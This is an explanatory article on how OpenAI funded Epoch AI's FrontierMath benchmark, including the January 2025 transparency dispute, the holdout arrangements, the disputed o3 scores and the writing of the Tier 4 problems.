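# OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath Tier 4 mathematics problems

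## What FrontierMath is and how OpenAI came to pay for it, 2024

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of mathematics problems with checkable answers that researchers use to compare AI models. Specialists wrote the full set of 350 problems for the benchmark, and almost all of them remain unpublished. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that studies trends in AI, launched FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paid for the problems in two commissions. The first covered 300 problems, known as Tiers 1–3, which range from hard undergraduate level to early research. The second covered 50 research-level problems, known as Tier 4, which Epoch finished in mid-2025. OpenAI was therefore paying for a test that would be used on its own models, and it received many of the questions under both commissions.

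Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, and when that text includes a benchmark's problems or answers, the model's score overstates what it can do. Researchers call this contamination. A developer who holds the problems can also benefit without training on them, by running each trial version of a model on the test and keeping whichever changes raise the score. The usual protection is a holdout set, which consists of problems that the tester keeps wholly or partly from the developer so that it can test the developer's models independently. Contamination was one of Epoch AI's reasons for building FrontierMath. According to Epoch's *2024 Impact Report*, the existing tests of reasoning were often contaminated, and the best models were also close to full marks on them.

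Most of Epoch AI's money comes from grants and donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that its largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, which gave $4.1 million in April 2024 and $8.5 million a year later. Epoch lists OpenAI separately, under collaborations and consultations, for "Developing the FrontierMath benchmark" in 2024/25, without giving an amount. Epoch raised $7 million from all donors and collaborators in 2024 and spent $3 million.

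### How a problem works

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark and set three conditions for its problems. Each problem has to be new and unpublished, a program has to be able to check its answer, and a solver who has not done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing it. Automatic checking rules out the written proofs that make up most of a mathematician's work. Each problem instead has a definite answer, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and a script compares the submitted answer with the known one. Reviewers look for shortcuts that would let a solver skip the reasoning.

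Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes how a test runs. The model may reason at length and execute Python code. When it is ready, it submits a short Python function that must return the answer within 30 seconds. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none, however good the reasoning.

Epoch has published a few problems with full solutions. One of them, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems*, concerns sets of four 1000-by-1000 matrices of complex numbers. Each matrix must be its own inverse. Three of the six pairs must obey a particular multiplication rule, and the other three must commute, meaning the order of multiplication makes no difference. The solver has to find how many different sets exist, counting two sets as the same if a change of coordinates turns one into the other.

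The way in is to recognise the rules. Take five objects in a row and consider the four swaps of neighbouring objects: those swaps obey exactly the same rules as the four matrices. Together they generate all 120 rearrangements of the five objects, a structure that mathematicians call the symmetric group S₅. Each permitted set of matrices is therefore a way of making S₅ act on a 1000-dimensional space, which mathematicians call a representation. Every representation of S₅ breaks up into indivisible pieces, and these come in seven kinds, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. What remains is a problem about small change: how many ways are there to make 1,000 from coins worth 1, 4, 5 and 6, when the first three values each come in two designs? The answer is the coefficient of t¹⁰⁰⁰ in the expansion of

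1 / [(1 − t)² (1 − t⁴)² (1 − t⁵)² (1 − t⁶)]

and it comes to 625,243,878,951.

Nobody will guess a twelve-digit number, but a solver who spots S₅ behind the conditions needs only a standard table and a few lines of code to finish, which shows a weakness of the format. Epoch rates the problem medium-low in difficulty. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a March 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argues that problems with a number for an answer usually call for different skills from problems that ask for a proof, and that creative ones are surprisingly hard to write. Its main evidence was that o3-mini, by OpenAI's account, solved 32% of FrontierMath with the help of Python, yet the post's author knew of no recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, that the model could solve. A mathematician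 who had written problems for FrontierMath agreed in the comments that they varied greatly in how guessable they were. These models are long out of date, but the criticism of the format is still fair, because the script checks only the final answer and not the reasoning behind it.

### From the pilot to the launch

Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software-hosting company GitHub, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath, Epoch AI disclosed in a footnote to its January 2025 statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The pilot seems to have aimed for easier problems than the final benchmark. In a comment under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous user meemi, an adviser to the pilot recalled mainly recommending that the team, which was then concentrating on Olympiad-level problems, move up to research level.

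Producing hundreds of research-level problems cost money, and Epoch AI approached several potential funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied the funding and some technical expertise. Under the agreement, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. Epoch's statement does not give the contract's date, but it must have been in force by the launch in early November 2024, because Epoch asked for that permission beforehand.

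In a 2024 job advert, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, Epoch AI sought up to three people with doctoral-level mathematics. It offered full-time writers $2,000 a month, plus $300 for each of the easiest acceptable questions and up to $1,000 for each of the hardest. Based on the pilot, Epoch expected a full-time writer to earn about $10,000 a month and contribute between 30 and 100 questions over the project. In September it hired Elliot Glazer, who had recently finished a doctorate in mathematics, to work on the benchmark, according to Scientific American. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed by the launch. One LessWrong commenter used Epoch's job adverts to estimate that the whole benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The commenter assumed about a thousand problems, more than three times as many as OpenAI commissioned, so the estimate may well be too high.

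The advert also set security rules. Writers had to keep questions and answers off any service that might store them on third-party servers, and Epoch named Slack, Discord and Google Drive as examples. According to meemi's post, contractors also signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email. These rules guarded against problems accidentally getting onto the internet and then into training data. They did not protect against a sponsor with a contractual right to the problems, and the advert mentioned no sponsor.

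Epoch launched FrontierMath on 8 November 2024. Besiroglu and colleagues had tested six leading models, among them OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave each ample time to think and a Python environment to experiment in. None solved more than 2% of the problems, while the best models were scoring above 90% on GSM-8K and MATH, two older mathematics benchmarks. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, looked at some of the research-level problems and called them "extremely challenging". Timothy Gowers, another medallist, said those he saw "looked like things I had no idea how to solve".

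Models have since scored much higher. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved half of Tiers 1–3 in 2026. Epoch has also found more errors in the problems than it first expected. At launch, it estimated from a second review of a random sample that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. In June 2026 it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These errors cannot account for the November 2024 results, though, because the models failed on nearly all the problems and more than half needed no correction.

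Epoch did not name a sponsor when it launched FrontierMath. It had asked OpenAI to let it disclose the funding but did not yet have permission. meemi found that the first four versions of the technical paper did not acknowledge OpenAI. Ars Technica reported that the questions stayed unpublished "so that AI companies can't train against it", although OpenAI had already commissioned them.

### 20 December 2024

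OpenAI ended a twelve-day run of product announcements on 20 December with a livestream about a new reasoning model, o3, starting at 10 a.m. in San Francisco (Willison 2024, *Live blog*). OpenAI's chart showed o3 scoring 25.2% on FrontierMath, against 2.0% for the best earlier model (reproduced in The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). Six weeks earlier, every model had done poorly on the benchmark, and now o3 had apparently solved a quarter of its problems. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer, by then Epoch's lead mathematician, was shocked and expected a model that good to "crush the IMO" (the International Mathematical Olympiad).

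The figure was OpenAI's own. Epoch AI took no part in the test and believes that OpenAI may have used an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems, more computing time, or more elaborate tools around the model. Glazer later pointed out that the announcement contained two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more, and that Epoch did not know what produced the higher one. Outsiders could not try to repeat the result because OpenAI released no version of o3 to the public that day. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that o3 scored closer to 10% when Epoch ran its own test in April 2025, though that test used a different release of the model and a different set of problems.

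On the same day, Epoch posted a fifth version of the technical paper with a new sentence: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, also thanked OpenAI on Twitter and wrote that the company had "recently" given permission to make its support public.

The order of these events was later disputed. In the original January post, meemi guessed that the revised paper had appeared just after the o3 announcement. Meemi withdrew the guess after checking the times and finding that the paper had gone up about seven hours before the livestream, shortly before 3 a.m. in San Francisco. Meemi did not establish the hour of Besiroglu's tweet. The corrected order agrees with Epoch AI's account that OpenAI gave permission before the o3 announcement, and it means Epoch did not wait for the result to become public before naming its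 sponsor. The public still had little chance to learn of the funding before the announcement, since few people would have noticed one added sentence in a technical paper in the hours before the livestream, and there had been no disclosure in the six weeks before that.

The word "support" in that sentence was also vague. It might have meant computing credits or advice, as one reader of meemi's post objected. Epoch AI did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had access to most of them and their solutions. In January, Epoch conceded that it had not made the ownership and access terms clear in December. Its annual report for 2024 also omits them. The report calls OpenAI "the benchmark sponsor" and FrontierMath a "private benchmark", so a reader could assume that OpenAI had no access either. Someone comparing 25.2% with 2.0% in December 2024 had no way of knowing that the company with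 the higher score also held the questions. Knowing this would not have shown the score to be false, but it would have given the public a reason to wait for an independent test.

Within a day of the o3 result, Besiroglu announced Tier 4, an extension to the benchmark with problems harder than any in the first three tiers. Its stated aim was to match "an entire top mathematics department". Epoch confirmed the following month that OpenAI had commissioned these problems too.

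## The January 2025 criticism and Epoch AI's account of the terms

For four weeks after the o3 announcement, the public knew only that OpenAI had given FrontierMath "support". More became public in mid-January 2025, when meemi, a former Epoch AI contractor, complained on LessWrong that Epoch had not told contributors about OpenAI's role. Epoch apologised in the comments and published an account of its contract on 23 January.

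### What Epoch told the contributors

According to meemi, Epoch did not tell the project's mathematicians who was funding it, either while they were writing problems or on 20 December, when OpenAI's name was added to the technical paper. Meemi believed that even some of the paper's named authors did not know. Most contributors, in meemi's view, assumed that the questions would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test. Some of them worried about the risks of advanced AI and might not have wanted to help a company build more capable models. Meemi argued that they should have had the facts when deciding whether to take part. Meemi also raised a smaller concern that the pay was unfair, since many people will work for less at a nonprofit funded mostly by philanthropy than they would for OpenAI.

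Besiroglu replied for Epoch on 19 January, writing, "We made a mistake in not being more transparent about OpenAI's involvement." The contract had stopped Epoch from naming its funder or revealing that OpenAI had access to much of the data, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, without naming the lab, but it had not done this systematically.

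Four days later, Epoch AI added that the agreement had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. This fits with Besiroglu's comment, because the secrecy he described covered OpenAI's name and its access to the data. But the contract therefore doesn't explain why Epoch told only some contributors that an AI company was paying. One LessWrong reader suspected that Epoch kept quiet because some mathematicians would have turned the work down. Another suggested a more innocent explanation, that the staff who recruited the mathematicians may not have been in the meetings with OpenAI.

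Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said six contributors had told her that they did not know OpenAI would have privileged access and would have reconsidered taking part had they known, according to Shapiro (2025), in *Epoch AI Faces Criticism Over OpenAI Funding Transparency for FrontierMath*. Her report is second-hand, and six is at most a tenth of the people who wrote problems. Still, their complaint was about OpenAI's access, which Besiroglu said Epoch was not free to disclose to anyone.

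Other contributors had guessed more about the funding. One mathematician commented on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* (2025), a LessWrong post by 7vik, a pseudonymous user who had helped meemi. The mathematician recalled inferring from the start that the project had an industry sponsor and that OpenAI was the obvious candidate, and drafting an email to withdraw but never sending it. In hindsight, the mathematician was glad to have stayed.

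Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a different grievance. He had told the journal Science that if AI could get anywhere on FrontierMath, it was "game over for mathematicians", and he later said in an online discussion, Ericson and Rute's *Open open benchmarks* (2025), that he felt tricked into publicising a stunt. Jason Rute, an AI researcher, thought Buzzard had a point, because Epoch had made the whole benchmark sound like research mathematics when about a quarter of it was at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad or an undergraduate course.

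The mix of problems also affects how impressive o3's 25.2% score was. As 7vik pointed out, OpenAI had not said which problems the model solved, and a quarter of the benchmark's problems were in Tier 1, the easiest tier. Glazer had already written in December that o3 solved problems in all three tiers. Of the problems Epoch had seen models solve, he put about 40% in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. Tiers 1 and 3 are about the same size, so models solved Tier 1 problems at roughly four times the rate of Tier 3 problems.

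### Whether access helped OpenAI

The critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and demanded to know whether the company had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, reported that OpenAI had not answered the same question from Fortune by 21 January. Besiroglu had partly answered it two days earlier, saying that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" with Epoch not to train its models on the problems.

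One reader urged Epoch to get OpenAI's promise in writing and offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse. A contributor to the benchmark doubted that a written promise would help much, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had complied, and developers often train on test data without noticing. The first reader agreed but thought breaking a written promise would be legally riskier if a whistleblower came forward.

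7vik thought that OpenAI had probably kept its word, because the problems were too valuable as a test to waste on training, but worried more about subtler uses. Outsiders suspected that reasoning models such as o3 relied on a second model, called a process reward model, which scores each step of a line of reasoning so that the system can pursue promising lines and drop the others. To check those scores, a developer needs hard problems with full solutions, such as those in FrontierMath. OpenAI could use them this way without breaking its verbal promise, though 7vik did not claim that it had.

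Commenters raised the simpler possibility that OpenAI could use the problems for hill climbing, which means keeping whichever changes to a model raise its score. OpenAI would learn far less from the test if only Epoch could run it, and only on finished models. Another commenter doubted that the advantage was large, because OpenAI could set aside some of its own training problems or hire mathematicians to write new ones. 7vik conceded that hiring them would not have taken OpenAI much longer. Access therefore probably saved OpenAI some time and money at most, though a contributor who did not want to help OpenAI at all could still object.

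OpenAI's most detailed reply came on 23 January from Nat McAleese, one of its researchers. An Effective Altruism Forum user, bruce, copied it into a running summary of the dispute. McAleese wrote that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath data "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all". He said it had not trained on the problems, on anything derived from or inspired by them, or on data aimed at the benchmark. He added that his team had downloaded the problems long after fixing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to announce.

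If McAleese's account is accurate, it rules out 7vik's subtler uses as well as training, at least for the o3 that OpenAI announced in December. It is plausible because mathematicians started writing the problems only in about September. Meemi, who had repeated a rumour that OpenAI used the problems to validate its models, accepted that the rumour was wrong if McAleese was right. But nobody outside OpenAI could confirm McAleese's account, and it did not cover later models. After December, OpenAI had both the problems and o3's scores on them, and the verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, restricted only training. Meemi expected OpenAI to use the problems to guide its future models.

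Rute thought people were being too hard on Epoch. For years, researchers had more or less taken OpenAI and Google at their word when the companies said they tried not to train on public benchmarks, and he asked why this benchmark should be different. One difference is that OpenAI was the only company that could study it.

### The statement of 23 January

Epoch AI set out the main terms in its statement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them, which Epoch described as typical of commissioned work. OpenAI had access to the problem statements and the solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 problems. Epoch could not share the questions or answers with anyone else, including OpenAI's competitors, without OpenAI's written permission.

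Epoch kept an important part of its independence, the freedom to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. Without that right, OpenAI could have blocked a poor score for one of its own models or a good score for a competitor's.

Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. It was contacting existing contributors individually. Tier 4 had already been commissioned, so Epoch would soon have to act on these promises.

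Epoch did not say how much OpenAI had paid, and it did not mention the verbal agreement on training or any other limit on what OpenAI could do with the problems. OpenAI owns the problems, so that agreement may be the only thing that stops it from training on them. Epoch admitted that it had "not communicated clearly enough" about the relationship, which meemi considered an understatement because Epoch had promoted FrontierMath as a benchmark that eliminated concerns about contamination.

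### The holdout

Epoch's descriptions of the holdout set changed several times in five weeks. According to meemi, Besiroglu wrote on Twitter on 20 December that the set had independent funding. On 19 January he called it "unseen-by-OpenAI" and wrote as if it already existed. Glazer corrected him the same day, saying that Epoch was still developing the set. In a Reddit comment, Glazer added that the set would let Epoch test o3 on problems OpenAI had no prior exposure to. On 23 January, Epoch wrote that it was "finalizing" the set, that OpenAI owned it along with the rest of the problems, and that OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions.

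The holdout was still unfinished in late January, so Epoch could not have used it to check the December score. OpenAI owned the holdout, and Epoch's statement did not explain the earlier claim of independent funding. The plan may have changed, or Besiroglu may have had a different set in mind. Only the solutions were "unseen." Some people missed the correction, and on 26 January Rute was still defending Epoch on the grounds that it had a set of problems OpenAI had never seen.

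The set was slightly larger than planned. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that OpenAI had the statements of all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237, leaving 53 solutions withheld.

Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate in economics, thought that a solutions-only holdout like this was an illusion. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* (2025), he argued that the problems are useful only if mathematicians can solve them, and that if Epoch can pay for solutions, so can OpenAI, which could even pay the people who wrote the problems. Romer compared OpenAI to a rich pupil who is the only one to get the exam questions in advance and has plenty of help preparing answers. The exam is still unfair even if a few of the questions come without solutions.

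At $1,000 a question, the top rate in Epoch's 2024 job advert, 50 questions would cost $50,000. OpenAI could easily afford to have them solved, even at several times that price. Withholding the solutions does give some protection against carelessness, because OpenAI cannot accidentally train on answers it does not have, and its researchers cannot use them to automatically score one experimental model after another. But it does little to stop a company that is determined to cheat. Relying on the holdout therefore requires trusting OpenAI not to work out the answers, and a holdout is meant to make that kind of trust unnecessary. In the discussion that Rute took part in, Joseph Myers preferred the stricter method of running models offline on problems their developers have never received and using each problem only once, as a prize competition for AI models already did.

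Romer and Glazer also disagreed about OpenAI's motives. Glazer personally believed that the o3 score was legitimate and that OpenAI had "no incentive to lie about internal benchmarking performances", although Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test. Romer replied that this reasoning suits academic science, where being caught in a lie ends a researcher's career. He argued that in a market where one company may take everything, a lie only has to last until the company has an unbeatable lead. His argument was about technology companies in general, and he gave no direct evidence that OpenAI had lied about o3. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently.

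### Epoch tests o3, April 2025

Epoch published its own results on 18 April 2025, within days of o3's public release. The model solved about 10% of the problems, compared with the 25.2% that OpenAI had reported in December. Two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and o3-mini, did better than o3. TechRepublic reported that o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%. Epoch had used its right to publish, even though the result was unflattering to its sponsor. Romer had wrongly expected OpenAI to prevent any such test.

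Epoch AI suggested that the gap might come from better tools, more computing time, or the use of different problems. It said OpenAI may have used the 180 problems from November 2024, while Epoch used 290 from February 2025.

The change of problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the later set included all 180, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the new ones would still score almost 16%. Errors in the problems are also unlikely to explain the gap. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five in June 2026, after both tests, so the errors could have lowered either score.

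There is better evidence that computing time mattered. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that o3 scored above 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings" (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). The lower of OpenAI's two published scores for o3 matches Epoch's 10%. A similar gap had already appeared with o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's. Glazer had the written reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring o3-mini run and described it in March as extremely long. It took the form of an internal dialogue in which the model often found its mistakes and went back to try another path. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get that level of performance from o3-mini.

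The released o3 was also a different model from the December version. OpenAI confirmed this to the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that had tested the December version on ARC-AGI-1, its benchmark of abstract puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the December version scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with far more, while the released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. The drop suggests that o3's lower score on FrontierMath may have had nothing to do with who owned the problems. But the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI had trained the December model on three quarters of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and had not trained the released model on it directly.

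Epoch's 10% was therefore a fair estimate of how the released o3 performed, but it could not confirm or refute the 25.2%, which was the score of a model that OpenAI had not released. Epoch's evaluation also wasn't the test that Glazer had described in January, on problems that OpenAI had never seen, because OpenAI was entitled to the statements of all 290 problems and the solutions to most of them.

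## How the Tier 4 problems were commissioned, written and divided, December 2024 to July 2025

Besiroglu announced Tier 4 in December 2024, and Epoch AI dated the finished set 1 July 2025. OpenAI had already commissioned Tier 4 when Epoch published the terms of the first commission. Most of the Tier 4 problems were written after that, so the disclosure promises Epoch made in January 2025 applied to them.

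### Recruiting research mathematicians

The Tier 4 problems had to come from research mathematicians, and Epoch struggled to interest them. Aravind Asok, a mathematician who later took part, describes the slow start in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (2025). In its first messages, early in 2025, Epoch offered money for a problem of a particular type. Many recipients did not know Epoch and either found the offer implausible or did not care about the money. Mathematicians discussed the requests at a large mathematics conference in Seattle that January, where some were reportedly sceptical about supplying problems for pay.

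According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, a mathematician would earn $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. Epoch's top rate for the first commission, in 2024, had been $1,000 a question. OpenAI did not release o4-mini until mid-April 2025, so Epoch probably set these terms late in the project, and its January offer may have been different.

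To speed things up, Epoch held a symposium in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May. It advertised the event on social media and emailed mathematicians directly. Glazer interviewed some applicants, who also had to produce a draft problem. Asok reports that Epoch paid for travel and lodging and gave each participant a $1,500 stipend. About 30 people came, most from California, and worked in five groups: number theory, analysis, algebraic geometry, combinatorics, and topology and geometry.

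Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* lists a judge for each field: Ken Ono (University of Virginia) for number theory, Paata Ivanisvili (UC Irvine) for analysis, Ravi Vakil (Stanford) for algebraic geometry, Igor Pak (UCLA) for combinatorics and Sergei Gukov (Caltech) for topology. The judges were to assess every problem in their field, including those Epoch had collected before the symposium. They were also to give an award for the best problem, based on its originality, the depth of its solution and how long they expected it to remain unsolved by AI.

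Epoch AI (2026) reported that mathematicians designed or improved most of the Tier 4 problems at the symposium. Scientific American gives a much smaller number, ten questions that the model had failed to solve by the end of the weekend. Both accounts can be true if the participants spent much of their time improving problems already in draft.

### What made a problem acceptable

Asok lists three criteria. A computer had to be able to check the answer, and random attempts or simple brute force had to have almost no chance of finding it. These two were much the same as for the earlier tiers. The third was that if the solution needed heavy computation, the author had to supply scripts that produced the answer in less than an hour on standard hardware, starting only from standard knowledge of the field.

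Epoch's tests gave the models a tighter limit than the authors had. Each piece of Python code a model runs must finish within 30 seconds, and nothing stays in memory from one piece to the next. When an author's script takes most of an hour, a model has to split the computation into many short pieces or find a more efficient method.

These rules exclude much of what mathematicians mean by research. A researcher usually does not know the answer in advance, or whether anyone can compute it, and part of the work is deciding which questions deserve study. Most participants therefore thought they were writing suitable problems rather than research problems, and one geometer found it quite difficult to write anything interesting under the rules. Tier 4 is research-level mainly in the techniques its problems require. Epoch AI asked each participant to bring a problem that tested mastery of a method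 from their own research.

Most participants arrived with a draft problem but little idea of what a model would find hard. They spent much of the first day giving their drafts to models and reading the reasoning traces, the working a model shows before its answer. Sometimes a trace showed that the model had found the right answer by solving a much simpler, related problem. The participant then knew to strengthen the draft so that the two problems had different answers.

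The models' weaknesses varied by field. In combinatorics they handled standard methods well but failed when a problem took several steps and some ingenuity, even when the authors gave them the relevant literature or the correct first steps. In topology they could not draw and manipulate a knot diagram. In algebraic geometry their response could change when an author restated a problem about geometric shapes in terms of the corresponding algebra, although human specialists switch between the two easily. A problem's wording may therefore account for some of its difficulty for a model.

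Epoch also asked for problems that would be hard for future models. Authors worried when a model's trace looked close to a solution, because a slightly better model might solve the problem.

Paying for problems that o4-mini failed had the side effect of selecting for the weaknesses of one OpenAI model. That model was bound to score badly on the finished set, and closely related models may have started at a small disadvantage to other companies' models. Any resulting bias in the benchmark would therefore have been against OpenAI, its sponsor.

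### Two accounts of the weekend

Scientific American described the symposium as a "clandestine mathematical conclave" of thirty of the world's most renowned mathematicians, who had signed a non-disclosure agreement that allowed them to communicate only through the messaging app Signal. Asok disputes this description. The event was closed to the public, but he writes that it was not secret "in any dramatic or clandestine sense", and that the non-disclosure agreement covered only information about the problems. He calls the participants a "rather thin cross-section" of mathematicians with some interest in AI. He is more convincing about the secrecy than about the participants, since Epoch had a public website for the symposium with the date, the city and the judges' names.

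The two accounts also differ on how well the models did. Ono told the magazine that he had given o4-mini an open question in number theory that he thought suitable for a doctoral student, and watched it produce a correct solution in about ten minutes. He called its reasoning "frightening". According to the article, the model took minutes to do work that would take an expert weeks or months. Asok does not discuss Ono's problem, but he thinks claims that the models "solved" problems need qualification, because some of the correct answers came from shortcuts. Stories of the models' successes also spread between groups and created an echo effect. On speed, he points out that calculators have long added numbers faster than mathematicians can.

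Neither man was a detached observer. Ono was a judge and did freelance consulting for Epoch, as the magazine disclosed. Five colleagues helped Asok with his account, including Vakil, another of the judges. The article also confuses the benchmark's history. According to the article, OpenAI ordered the first 300 problems to track the progress of o4-mini, but OpenAI released that model several months after the benchmark's launch.

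### What Epoch told the Tier 4 contributors

On the symposium's website, under the heading "Supported by OpenAI", Epoch AI thanked the company for its financial support and disclosed that OpenAI could see the problems "for evaluations", except for some that Epoch was keeping back for its own tests. The page describes the symposium as upcoming, so applicants could probably read the notice before deciding whether to attend.

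This disclosure was much better than in 2024, when many contributors did not learn who had paid until their work was done. Epoch kept the main part of the January promise by naming the sponsor and disclosing that the sponsor would see problems. But Epoch gave no numbers, so a mathematician could not tell how likely OpenAI was to receive a particular problem. Epoch also did not say who would own the problems. The words "for evaluations" suggest a limited purpose, but they do not ban training or rule out hill climbing.

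Some mathematicians wrote problems before the symposium. They could have read Epoch's January statement, in which it mentioned that OpenAI had commissioned harder problems, but there is no public record of what Epoch told them individually.

### Who has which problems

Epoch published two of the 50 problems as examples and computes its scores on the other 48. OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28 of those, and Epoch withholds both from OpenAI for the remaining 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. These counts are for the set Epoch delivered in 2025, before it removed seven problems in June 2026.

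| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems commissioned | 300 | 50 |
| Published as examples | 10 | 2 |
| Unpublished | 290 | 48 |
| Unpublished statements that OpenAI has | 290 | 28 |
| Unpublished solutions that OpenAI has | 237 | 28 |
| Solutions withheld | 53 (18%) | 20 (42%) |
| Owner | OpenAI | Probably OpenAI, but Epoch has not clearly said so |
| When contributors could learn of OpenAI's role | Mostly after writing: its name in December 2024, its access in January 2025 | Before the symposium, from its website; earlier writers, from the January statement |

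The 53 withheld solutions in Tiers 1–3 follow from Epoch AI's later figures. In January 2025 it had announced 50.

The evidence on who owns Tier 4 is indirect. meemi took Epoch AI's January statement to mean that OpenAI would own these problems too. Epoch wrote only that OpenAI had commissioned them, but it had explained a few paragraphs earlier that the client typically owns commissioned work. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* also suggests that OpenAI owns them, since it contrasts a newer collection of unsolved problems, "owned solely by Epoch", with Tiers 1–4, which OpenAI funded. Ownership would not by itself give OpenAI access to the 20 withheld problems, since OpenAI also owns the 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3 that it does not have.

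### What a full holdout adds

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Romer had called for a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. Twenty of the Tier 4 problems meet that demand. Romer had objected to the holdout in Tiers 1–3 because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the problems whose answers it lacked. OpenAI doesn't have the questions for those 20 Tier 4 problems, so it can't have them solved or use them for hill climbing.

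The division also lets Epoch check for over-fitting, in which a model does better on problems its developer could study than on equally hard ones the developer could not. Epoch can compare a model's scores on the two sets. If OpenAI's models did much better on the 28 problems than on the 20, and other companies' models did not, that would be evidence that access had helped.

The check has two weaknesses. The sets are small, so each withheld problem is worth five percentage points. For a model that solves about a third of the problems, the gap between the sets would have to approach 30 points before luck was an unlikely explanation. The comparison also assumes that the two sets are about equally hard. When Epoch gave the numbers, it did not explain how it chose the 20 withheld problems, and the assumption is much safer if it chose them at random than if it chose them by hand.

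Withholding problems also has a practical limit, because Epoch has to send the statement of every withheld problem through OpenAI's computers to test OpenAI's models on it. The models' attempts pass through those computers too, but the correct answers stay with Epoch. The same is true of every other company whose models Epoch tests on that company's own service.

Epoch AI has published the standard instructions that it sends with each problem, so anyone with access to stored logs could easily find the problems by searching for that text. A Hacker News commenter whom meemi quoted thought it "quite unlikely" that companies would do this, and there is no evidence that OpenAI has. A company that did would have the statements without the solutions, as OpenAI does for the 53 problems in Tiers 1–3, and Romer's objection would apply again.

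OpenAI offers a protection against this risk. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers of its API, the service through which other programs use its models, that it will not keep their prompts or the models' responses after processing a request. It also promises not to train on business customers' data unless they opt in. Epoch does not mention any such arrangement with OpenAI in its notes on testing. Its only remark on the subject is that it ran DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from a Chinese developer, through another company, Fireworks, "for data security". It could do so because DeepSeek publishes its models for others to run. OpenAI does not publish its leading models, so Epoch could not avoid the risk in the same way.

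In autumn 2025, Epoch AI typed the 48 problems into the web apps for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, because none of the three had an API at the time. OpenAI's promise to API customers would not cover web app sessions, though Epoch may have had other protections.

Some problem statements may have reached OpenAI even earlier. Scientific American reported that participants had to avoid email in case a language model scanned it and learned from the problems. But they also spent the weekend giving their drafts to o4-mini. If they used OpenAI's ordinary service, early versions of some withheld problems could be in the company's records. Neither the magazine nor Asok mentions which accounts they used or whether anyone had turned off data storage.

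### The price and the contract

OpenAI and Epoch AI have not published the Tier 4 contract or its price, and Epoch AI lists the two commissions as a single engagement. No written ban on training is public. The only known restriction is the "verbal agreement" that Besiroglu described in his reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* in January 2025, before most of Tier 4 existed. He did not say whether it would cover new problems.

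At the reported rates, the authors would have earned roughly $420,000 in total, with $375,000 for 50 problems at $7,500 each and $45,000 for 30 stipends of $1,500. This estimate assumes that every problem in the final set earned the full reward, that Epoch paid nothing for rejected problems, and that all 30 attendees received the stipend. If Epoch paid less for the problems it collected before the symposium, the true figure is lower. The whole project must have cost more than the authors' pay, since it also included travel, lodging, the judges, the prize and Epoch's own staff.

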